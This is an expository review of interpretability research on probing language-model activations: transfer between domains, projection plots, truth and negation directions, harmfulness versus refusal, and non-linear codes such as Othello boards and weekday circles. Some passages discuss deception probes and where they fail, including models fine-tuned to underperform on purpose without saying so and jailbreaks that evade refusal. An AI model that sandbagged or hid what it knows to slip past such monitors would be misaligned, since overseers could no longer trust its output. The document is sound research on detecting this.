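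A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on every one, so poor transfer between pairs of domains doesn't prove that they share no direction. In the earlier example, u alone would classify every dataset correctly, but a probe fitted where c always equals k learns u + v. Adding data in which c and k differ pushes the fit towards u. The joint probe was trained on examples from every domain, though, so its success shows that a shared boundary exists for these lies but doesn't show that the probe would detect a new kind.

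Ying and colleagues could account for nearly all the variation in transfer by comparing probe directions with

w_A·(Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)],

where w_A is the transferred probe, w_B is a probe trained on the target data, and Σ is the covariance of the target data. This "Mahalanobis cosine similarity" equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Much of this follows from the definition, because if w_B classifies the target data almost perfectly, w_A can do well there only by ranking examples in a similar way. The measure also needs labelled target data to fit w_B, so it can't replace a transfer test. It does show why the ordinary angle between two probes is a poor guide: directions in which the data barely varies affect the angle but hardly affect the scores.

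Some deception probes may work by detecting text that gives the deception away, such as a system prompt that tells the model to underperform. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that removing such text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. In models trained to underperform on purpose without saying so, AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered data. For biased behaviour, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered data.

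*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. The test keeps only questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then uses a hint to pressure the model into a different answer. It leaves out responses that mention the "answer key". A reader of the transcript can't tell whether an answer matches the one the model gave without pressure, so a probe that succeeds must use information that a reader can't get from the transcript.

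A boundary can fail on new data even if it tracked the concept itself in the original data, rather than something correlated with it, because a model may encode one concept differently in different settings. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied function vectors, which represent a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. These vectors affect how well the model does the task, but the vectors from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions for the same concept. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness also changes with the persona a model adopts.

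### Models fine-tuned on wrong answers

Fine-tuning can create a companion that is present in every test source. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Both versions used LoRA, which trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The "honest" version was trained on correct answers and the "dishonest" version on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then tested whether linear probes could distinguish the activations of the two versions.

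On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers of four models and 0.9997 in a fifth model, Pythia-1.4B. On exam questions from MMLU, the same probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000 for the four models and 0.913 for Pythia. But on reworded TruthfulQA questions, AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59, whether the rewording replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back.

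The near-perfect scores are weak evidence about honesty, because every "honest" activation came from one adapter and every "dishonest" activation from another. Zolfaghari tested this problem by training two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe told them apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) similarly found traces of fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random text. The adapters stay the same when the test moves from TruthfulQA to MMLU, so the probe could transfer just by detecting which adapter produced each activation.

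Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the average cosine between their directions was below 0.05. But the fingerprint's direction may differ between pairs of adapters, so the control pair's fingerprint need not resemble that of the honest and dishonest pair. A better test would be to train many adapters of each kind and evaluate the probe on adapters not used to train it.

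The probe's failure on paraphrases is also hard to explain by wording alone, because rewording a question is a smaller change than moving to college mathematics and shouldn't erase a fingerprint. Zolfaghari notes that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different LoRA settings, because the original computing environment was lost. Such a difference could partly explain the failure.

Even a boundary that survived every paraphrase would not show that the model has a hidden, correct belief. Zolfaghari distinguishes strategic deception, in which a model represents the truth but suppresses it, from "synthetic dishonesty", in which training simply optimises a model to give wrong answers. The separation shows that training on wrong answers rearranged the activations around the trained distinction. Because the probe's label records which training a model received, the probe could separate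 the honest and dishonest versions whether training had overwritten the correct answer or taught the model not to give it.

Testing whether the dishonest model retains a belief in the correct answer requires labeling the correct answer to each question and using only that model's activations. A probe would then have to identify the correct answer to new questions when the model gave a wrong one. Success would show that the correct answer is still decodable, but not that the model represents it as true and holds it back.

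## Projecting activations onto a few chosen directions

An AUROC of 0.55 on new data shows that a boundary has failed, but it doesn't show, for example, whether the two classes overlap everywhere or one group of examples lies on the wrong side. To find out, researchers often project the activations onto one, two or three directions and plot the coordinates. The plot leaves out almost all of the activations' dimensions, so what it shows depends on which directions they choose.

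### What a plot can establish

Two perpendicular unit vectors, v₁ and v₂, define a two-dimensional plot in which an activation h has coordinates z₁ = v₁·h and z₂ = v₂·h. If a line a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + b = 0 separates two classes in the plot, the hyperplane w·h + b = 0 with w = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ separates them in the full space, because w·h + b = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + b for every activation.

Classes that overlap in a projection can still be linearly separable in the full activation space. The six made-up activations from the first section overlap when projected onto the x axis, but the score x − y separates them completely. Overlap in a plot shows only that no linear boundary in the plotted coordinates separates the classes.

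Researchers sometimes subtract each group's average before plotting, for instance by centring statements about cities and statements about animals separately. A line that separates the classes in the plot then corresponds to several parallel hyperplanes, one per group, and there may be no single hyperplane that separates the classes in the original activations. Drawing two oblique directions as perpendicular doesn't affect separability, but it distorts the distances and angles in the plot.

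### Plots of random labels

Separation in a plot is convincing only if it holds for examples that played no part in choosing the axes. Suppose 200 activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and someone randomly assigns 100 of them to each class. The class averages still differ slightly in every coordinate by chance, and over 4,096 coordinates the differences add up. The length of the mean difference is about

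√(4,096 × 2/100) ≈ 9.

The two meaningless classes form clusters about nine standard deviations apart when projected onto this direction. New activations would form a single cluster halfway between them. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

Classes can look even better separated when projected onto a probe direction. If there are no more training examples than dimensions, a probe can usually give every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1, whatever the labels, so each class projects to a single point on the axis.

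The remedy is to plot only held-out activations, next to a second plot made the same way with shuffled labels. The second plot has to repeat every choice that used the labels, including the choice of layer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.938 for a single axis on held-out pairs of true and false statements, at the best layer of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.588 instead of 0.5, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664. A viewer who expected 0.5 could have mistaken a chance result for a weak signal. A probe on all the coordinates reached 0.989, so the single axis left out some information about truth.

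### Ways to choose the axes

| Axis | Rule for choosing it | Use of labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | Greatest variance | None | The concept may account for little variance |
| Mean difference | From one class average to the other | To compute it | It includes properties that vary with the concept |
| Probe direction | Best separation of training examples | To fit it | It includes directions that only cancel noise |
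| SAE feature | One entry in a learned dictionary | To pick it | The dictionary may split or miss the concept |
| Neuron | One unit of an MLP | To pick it | Many neurons may share the concept |

The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Separation along the first component is good evidence that a concept is linearly separable, because the labels don't affect the choice of axis, but a lack of separation is only weak evidence against it.

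In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) took pairs of statements with opposite truth values, subtracted one activation from the other at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, and computed the principal components of the differences. For statements comparing numbers, with activations taken at the full stop, the first three components classified truth with 56%, 52% and 56% accuracy, and the fourth with 94%. Anyone who plotted only the first three would have concluded that the activations did not encode truth. Choosing a later component by how well it separates the classes uses the labels, so the chosen component needs checking on held-out examples.

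Schouten and Bloem also propose a rule better suited to pairs. For centred activations x⁺ and x⁻ of the two statements in a pair, they choose the unit vector v that maximises

−Σ (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻),

summed over the pairs. A pair adds a lot to this sum if its members lie far from zero on opposite sides. The rule does not use the information about which member is true, so the axis can turn out to represent something else. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the best axis sorted answers by how pleasant they were, with "His guests went hungry" towards one end and "His guests were gracious" towards the other. The second-best axis predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Reading the examples at both ends of an axis is a cheap way to catch this kind of mislabelling.

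When the mean-difference and probe directions differ, a plot with a line joining the members of each pair can show why, as Schouten and Bloem explain. Suppose changing the concept always moves an activation along one direction t. The lines are then parallel to t, and their midpoints ideally lie on the boundary. If the model represents another feature along a direction that is not perpendicular to t, the boundary tilts and no longer crosses the lines at right angles.

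With only one concept to plot, the second axis is often the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the probe direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) plots activations from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. The two axes together accounted for about 34% of the variance on average. True and false statements about which country a city is in formed distinct clusters, while true and false statements about how many of five cities are in a given country looked almost completely mixed. But the probe for these counting statements had an AUROC of 0.82, meaning it scored the true statement higher in about 82% of true-false pairs. Because partial separation is hard to judge by eye, a plot should state the AUROC of its main axis.

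### Truth and negation

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark studied truth directions by plotting LLaMA-2 activations on their top two principal components. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed separate clusters, though the result depended on the layer. The datasets helped because each had one template and one topic, so truth was one of the few things that varied. In the 7-billion-parameter model, comparisons of numbers clustered instead by surface details, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty".

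The first component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. However, when Marks and Tegmark plotted city statements together with their negations at layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones along roughly perpendicular axes in the two sets. In earlier layers the axes pointed in opposite directions, and in later layers they aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that two features were involved, truth and something like close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". Association correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones.

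Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a formula. They approximated each activation as

h ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is what they call a polarity-sensitive truth direction. They fitted both by least squares to statements on six topics, using activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B.

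| Statement | τ | p | Position along t_G | Position along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 exactly when the claim without "not" is correct, so t_P is closer to the association feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed. It does not mark whether a sentence contains "not".

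The formula explains why a boundary fitted on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. The mean difference between the first two rows points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the step from false to true is 2(t_G − t_P), and it changes the score by

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the score does not separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, false negated statements score higher than true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P from the mean difference and leaves t_G.

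It also accounts for the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw. When t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between the affirmative and the negated truth direction is

(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²).

This measure is near −1 if t_P is much longer, 0 if the lengths are equal, and near 1 if t_G is much longer. Poulis and colleagues measured the two directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. A probe trained on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but generalised well to them in the middle layers.

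Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition at the layer Bürger and colleagues chose, not a universal property of truth directions. This conclusion seems right. The early layers apparently represent whether the city and the country match, and later layers combine this with the word "not".

Bürger and colleagues also checked the number of dimensions with principal components. They averaged the activations of true and false statements separately within each dataset, which removes most variation unrelated to truth. With affirmative and negated statements included, two components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance and had cosines of 0.87 and 0.93 with t_G and t_P. Adding statements with "and" or "or" produced no major third component. However, the analysis used only 24 averaged vectors, two from each of 12 datasets. After Bürger and colleagues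 removed t_G and t_P, true and false statements about cities also remained separable, so the activations contained other features that correlated with truth on that topic.

Schouten and Bloem found three axes where Bürger and colleagues found two. Their method used all four versions of each city statement. On held-out statements, the first axis separated true from false, the second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was correct, and the third separated affirmative from negated. The results are compatible because Bürger and colleagues centred the affirmative and negated datasets separately, which removes the third axis. In the plane of t_G and t_P, affirmative and negated statements are arranged as in XOR, so no line separates them.

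Projections can also improve a classifier. Bürger and colleagues projected activations onto t_G and onto a direction fitted to separate affirmative from negated statements. They adjusted the first coordinate for the length of the statement, then fitted a logistic regression to the two coordinates. On new topics this did no better than logistic regression on all 4,096 coordinates (93.9% against 94.5%). On role-played conversations, some of which gave the model an incentive to lie, it classified 95% of the clear replies correctly, against 79% for the regression on all coordinates. Restricting the classifier to two coordinates plausibly keeps it from fitting quirks of the training topics. The conversation test had only 104 clear replies, which one of the researchers labelled by hand.

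Even for simple statements, one truth axis may not be enough. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiclass classifiers to fit separate directions for "is true" and "is false". If these directions were exact opposites, their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions they span, would be 1. For the classifier that generalised better, it was 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model whether a statement was correct made the probe directions for simple factual statements almost perpendicular to those fitted without the question. True and false statements can therefore overlap on an axis fitted under a different prompt, even when truth is still linearly decodable.

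### Harmfulness and refusal

Two axes also help separate concepts that usually occur together. Language models tend to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates these two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore added harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

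They took activations at two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The unusual requests were harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At each position they compared these with two clusters, one of refused harmful requests and one of answered harmless requests. At the end of the instruction, the harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the refused harmful cluster. At the end of the prompt, they lay closer to the answered harmless cluster. The harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

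If closeness means ordinary distance to a cluster's average, the comparison is a projection. For cluster averages μ₊ and μ₋,

‖h − μ₋‖² − ‖h − μ₊‖² = 2(μ₊ − μ₋)·h + constant,

which is a score along the mean difference. Plotting the harmfulness score from the first position against the refusal score from the second gives four regions. One of them contains requests whose activations resemble those of harmful requests but which the model goes on to answer.

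Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally had low refusal scores, but that some kinds still had high harmfulness scores. On the refusal axis alone, these prompts would look like harmless requests. A detector based on the harmfulness score correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion on the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

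The plot is weaker evidence that the two concepts have different directions within one activation, because each score comes from a different token position and even a single concept's direction could change between positions. Projecting both concepts at the same position would settle this, and steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues provide separate evidence for the distinction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-OSS, also measuring harmfulness at the instruction and refusal at a later position. Its harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests with a d′ of 5.01 and has a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 81 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the harmfulness and refusal directions are probably related, though nearly perpendicular.

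### How many axes are enough

One can limit a probe to k directions and find the smallest k at which it still works, which is more systematic than trying different plots. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) did this for linguistic categories by restricting the rank of the probe's weight matrix, as Hewitt and Liang had done in their control experiments. A probe of rank k projects each activation onto k directions and classifies it using only those coordinates. The categories fitted into low-dimensional subspaces, some of which had a hierarchical structure.

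*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) extended this kind of result to 11 language models and six scientific topics. Activations for texts on different topics occupied low-dimensional subspaces and were linearly separable, more clearly in deeper layers. Separation also increased when the prompt asked for structured reasoning, even when the content stayed the same.

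The study's main strength is that it covers many models, since most results about directions come from only a few. But scientific topics are easy to separate because texts about different sciences use different words, and a classifier that counts words would probably separate them too. The low dimension is also unsurprising, because the differences between six class averages span at most five dimensions, whatever the width of the model. Saglam and colleagues also built an MLP that detects malicious prompts from final-layer activations. Because an MLP is nonlinear, its success does not show that malicious prompts are linearly separable from others.

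### Sparse autoencoder features and neurons

Finding a direction with a mean difference or a probe doesn't show what the direction encodes besides the target concept. SAE features and neurons are attractive as axes because an investigator can read the texts that activate each one and name it.

The value of an SAE feature is usually a nonlinear function of the activation rather than a plain projection. In a common design, the autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and replaces negative results with zero. A positive threshold on one such feature still corresponds to a hyperplane in the full space, but a line in a plot of two features may not. For example, a line separates the two classes of XOR points from the first section in a plot of x + y against max(0, x + y − 1), although no line separates them in the original square. To ensure that a line in the plot corresponds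 to a hyperplane, an investigator can plot h·d instead, where d is the direction that the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation.

When labels are used to pick the best feature from a large dictionary, that feature can separate the classes by chance. With 50 examples in each class and 16,384 features that rank the examples independently at random, the best feature would have an AUROC of about 0.73. The chosen feature therefore has to be tested on held-out examples, just as a probe does.

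Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a dictionary of this size to take apart a truth probe of the kind Bürger and colleagues developed, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. If feature i has value fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

The product fᵢ(w·dᵢ) is a better guide than w·dᵢ alone to which features make useful axes, because a feature that is rarely active on the dataset contributes almost nothing to the scores, even if its w·dᵢ is large. The sum of these products is only approximate, since the rebuilt activations had an average cosine of 0.89 with the originals. No feature in the dictionary can show a concept that lies in the part that was not rebuilt.

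Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the features by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 2 of the top 16 were among the 16 with the largest w·dᵢ. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed more answers than removing those aligned only with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) as finding that SAE features do not consistently improve on probes fitted without them. So SAE axes can suggest what a direction contains, but an ordinary probe is the better default for measuring how well a concept separates.

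Neurons don't require a learned dictionary. The weighted sum that an MLP neuron computes before its non-linear function is a projection plus a constant. Neurons are less arbitrary than the coordinates of the residual stream, because rotating a layer of neurons would change what their non-linear functions compute. The usual objection to using neurons is that a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The 2021 study of word representations also found that its linguistic subspaces mostly did not line up with individual neurons.

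Even a neuron that responds to a single concept can be a poor axis, because the concept may be spread across many neurons. One neuron might respond to requests about weapons, another to requests about fraud, and a dozen more to other kinds of harm. Each neuron would be easy to name, but a plot of any two would show most harmful requests mixed in with the harmless ones. A probe that combined all of the neurons could separate the two classes.

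## Concepts that a single hyperplane does not capture

When a linear probe scores near chance, the activations may contain no information about the concept, the investigator may have described the concept in terms the model does not use, or the model may encode it in a way that lets no hyperplane separate positive from negative examples. The best-known case in which researchers first chose the wrong explanation involves the board game Othello.

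### Black and white, mine and yours

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information about colours, rules or the board. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. They trained another model on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

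Li and colleagues then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20.4% in every layer, while an MLP probe had an error as low as 1.7%. On an untrained copy of the network, the MLP probe's error never fell below 25.4%, so the probe was not computing the board from the moves by itself. They concluded that the trained network represented the board non-linearly.

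In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. A black disc therefore switches label every turn.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy, earliest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
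| Black, white, empty | MLP | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The reason is the XOR arrangement from the first section. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. If the model stores m along some direction, black and white discs each lie on the positive side on half the turns and on the negative side on the other half. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares. Roughly half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that found all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%, as the linear probes did. An MLP can recover the colour because it can multiply m by t.

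The relative labels suit the rules of the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that a player only needs to know which discs are their own and which are the opponent's to tell whether a move is legal. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

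They also used the probe directions to edit the board, for example by pushing activations from "yours" towards "mine" for one square. The model's predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Edits based on the earlier non-linear probe did about as well, with 0.12. However, the board doesn't fully explain the model's play, because late in the game the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board.

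In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and concluded that these models learn the board layout too.

Relabelling can restore separability, but it can also be used to defend almost any claim of linearity. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron storing the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, and the second description fits better because Newton's law uses the square. New labels therefore need some support besides the probe's accuracy, which the attention heads and the edits provide in Othello.

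### Days of the week on a circle

The days of the week form a cycle, so whichever day comes first, a single direction cannot keep every day next to both of its neighbours. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B have the days of the week and the months each arranged in order around a circle. They grouped sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions that pointed in similar ways, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components of each reconstruction. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components.

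Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4° apart. The weekend can be separated by projecting onto the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday. Both are 25.7° from it and score cos 25.7° ≈ 0.90. Friday and Monday are 77.1° away and score 0.22, and the other days score below zero, so a threshold of 0.56 works. The same method separates any run of neighbouring days, including a single day.

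If the days of the week lie in order around a circle in a plane, no line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on each side of it always form an unbroken run. Equivalently, the convex hulls of the two groups overlap, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday. The best line classifies five of the seven days correctly. A line can pick out 42 different runs of one to six days, as well as all the days or none, which makes 44 of the 128 possible labellings. Cover's formula gives the same number for seven points in a plane.

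A curved boundary can separate some classes that a hyperplane cannot. A polynomial of degree k in the two coordinates changes sign at most 2k times around the circle. The labels for Monday, Wednesday and Friday change six times, so they need a cubic. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested this pattern with a parity task on a circle. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance and could not fit the 2N training points, while those of degree N scored 0.985 to 0.995 on held-out points.

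The calculation applies only to the plane of the circle. Real activations of the seven days also differ in other dimensions, and seven points in general position in six or more dimensions are separable under every labelling. A linear probe on full activations could therefore separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days even if the days do form a circle in that plane. A line in the plane can also separate any single day from the rest, so individual probes for "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on would all succeed without revealing the circle.

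### What the circle does in the model

Engels and colleagues tested the circle with questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, so having the circle is not enough for a model to answer them reliably.

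In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers these questions with ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a months question into a plain addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but the answer's circle can't be reliably decoded at that token until layers 22 to 25. These findings are compatible with the earlier edits, which changed which day the model read at the day's own token, because the circle encodes the input there while the arithmetic uses a different code.

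The points between the days also probably have no meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

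### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate shape for the numbers 0 to 99 in three language models. They approximate the activation for a number a as a matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one period T, this would be an ordinary spiral that climbs steadily as it turns. Here there are four periods, so the number's representation goes round four circles at different speeds as it climbs.

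A non-linear code of this form can still make some properties linearly separable. Even and odd numbers alternate around the period-10 circle, so no line in that plane separates them. But the cosine for T = 2 is +1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one, so a single direction separates them. The coordinate that increases with the number likewise separates numbers above 50 from those below.

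To test the fit, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with one number changed, then replaced the activation at that number with a reconstruction of the original number's activation. The spiral reconstruction raised the original answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for a reconstruction from the same number of principal components, and 3.09 for one from a polynomial. The spiral did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so numbers probably have other structure too.

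### Two features on one direction

A single direction can also encode two features, one in the sign of the projection and one in its size. Suppose sentences have projections of −3, −1, 1 and 3. The formal sentences are at 1 and 3, and the sentences about sport are at −1 and 1. A threshold at zero separates the formal sentences from the rest. The sentences about sport and the other sentences both have an average projection of zero, so the difference in means along this direction is zero, and the AUROC for sport is exactly 0.5. Squaring the projection separates them, because it gives 1 for sport and 9 for everything else.

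The weekday plane contains a similar code. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences expressing different degrees of certainty about which of two days an event fell on. As certainty fell, the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days but moved towards the centre. With evenly balanced wording, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller. The angle encodes the day, and the distance from the centre encodes the certainty. Averaged over all seven days, the activations for certain and uncertain sentences would have the same centre, so a linear probe restricted to this plane would do badly at detecting uncertainty. Lee and colleagues list another distance-based code, in which recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric layers.

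### Finding out why a linear probe failed

The most informative test is to fit linear, quadratic and small neural probes to the same activations, with the same data splits and controls.

| Result on held-out examples | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All three near chance | The information is absent, or the probes need more data or capacity | Other layers and positions, more examples |
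| Linear fails overall but works within subgroups | The labels mix the model's concept with another one | Relabel and refit |
| Linear fails, quadratic works | A product of two concepts, or a code in size or on a curve | Plot the quadratic probe's main axes |
| Only the neural probe works | A more complex code, or a probe that computes the concept itself | Untrained network, control task |

A concept can fit more than one row. Othello's colour labels fit the second row because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing on black's turns, and they would also fit the third if the current player can also be read linearly.

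*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example close to the first row. In the second layer of transformers trained with what it calls content supervision, a linear probe scored 0.961 and a neural probe scored 0.969. With size supervision, the scores were 0.560 and 0.525. Since the neural probe did no better there, a non-linear code probably does not explain the linear probe's low score.

Quadratic probes are a natural next step after linear ones. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of probes is linear in a finite number of adjustable coefficients and stays the same under every invertible affine change of coordinates, then it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. On an XOR task hidden in 64 dimensions, linear probes scored 0.501 and quadratic probes scored 1.000.

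A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, so it overfits easily. Projecting the activations onto a few principal components first reduces that number, as does restricting the probe to a product of two linear scores, (v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂), plus a linear term.

A quadratic probe scores an activation h as h·(Ah) + w·h + b, where A is a symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular axes, and the squared projection of h onto each axis adds to or subtracts from the score. If one eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than the others, a histogram of the projections onto its axis should show how the concept is encoded. In the sport example, the positives would form a band in the middle with negatives on both sides.

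The controls matter more for flexible probes. In the part-of-speech experiments described earlier, MLP probes memorised random tags far better than linear probes. Hewitt and Liang found that redesigning the MLP probe for a harder task, predicting which words depend on each other, made it more selective with little loss of accuracy. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy fell substantially for all three of its probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

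### Whether to trust a flexible probe

Those who prefer linear probes argue that a more flexible probe may itself compute the concept. Lee and Kondor give a clear example, although they don't present it as a problem. They trained further probes on the linear probe scores for a subject and a verb to tell whether the two agreed in number. A linear combination of the scores reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a product of two linear combinations reached 0.90 to 0.96. This shows that number is decodable at both words, but not that the model represents agreement, because the probe did the multiplication.

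*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies interventions that swap part of an activation for the corresponding part from another input and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Researchers usually find the part to swap with a linear map. Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that if the map can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm. They also got a 100% match between untrained language models and an algorithm for finding a sentence's indirect object, a task those models can't do. So an intervention doesn't automatically settle whether a non-linear code is real. The complexity of the map is still informative, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed.

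The opposing argument is that networks compute non-linear functions, so they need not store everything linearly. The Othello research supports this view better than people usually acknowledge. Anyone who accepted only linear probes in 2022 would have concluded that the model did not track the colours of the discs. The MLP probe correctly showed that the activations contained this information, a comparison with an untrained network showed that it did not come from the probe itself, and edits to the activations worked. The only mistake was to conclude that the model encoded the colours non-linearly.

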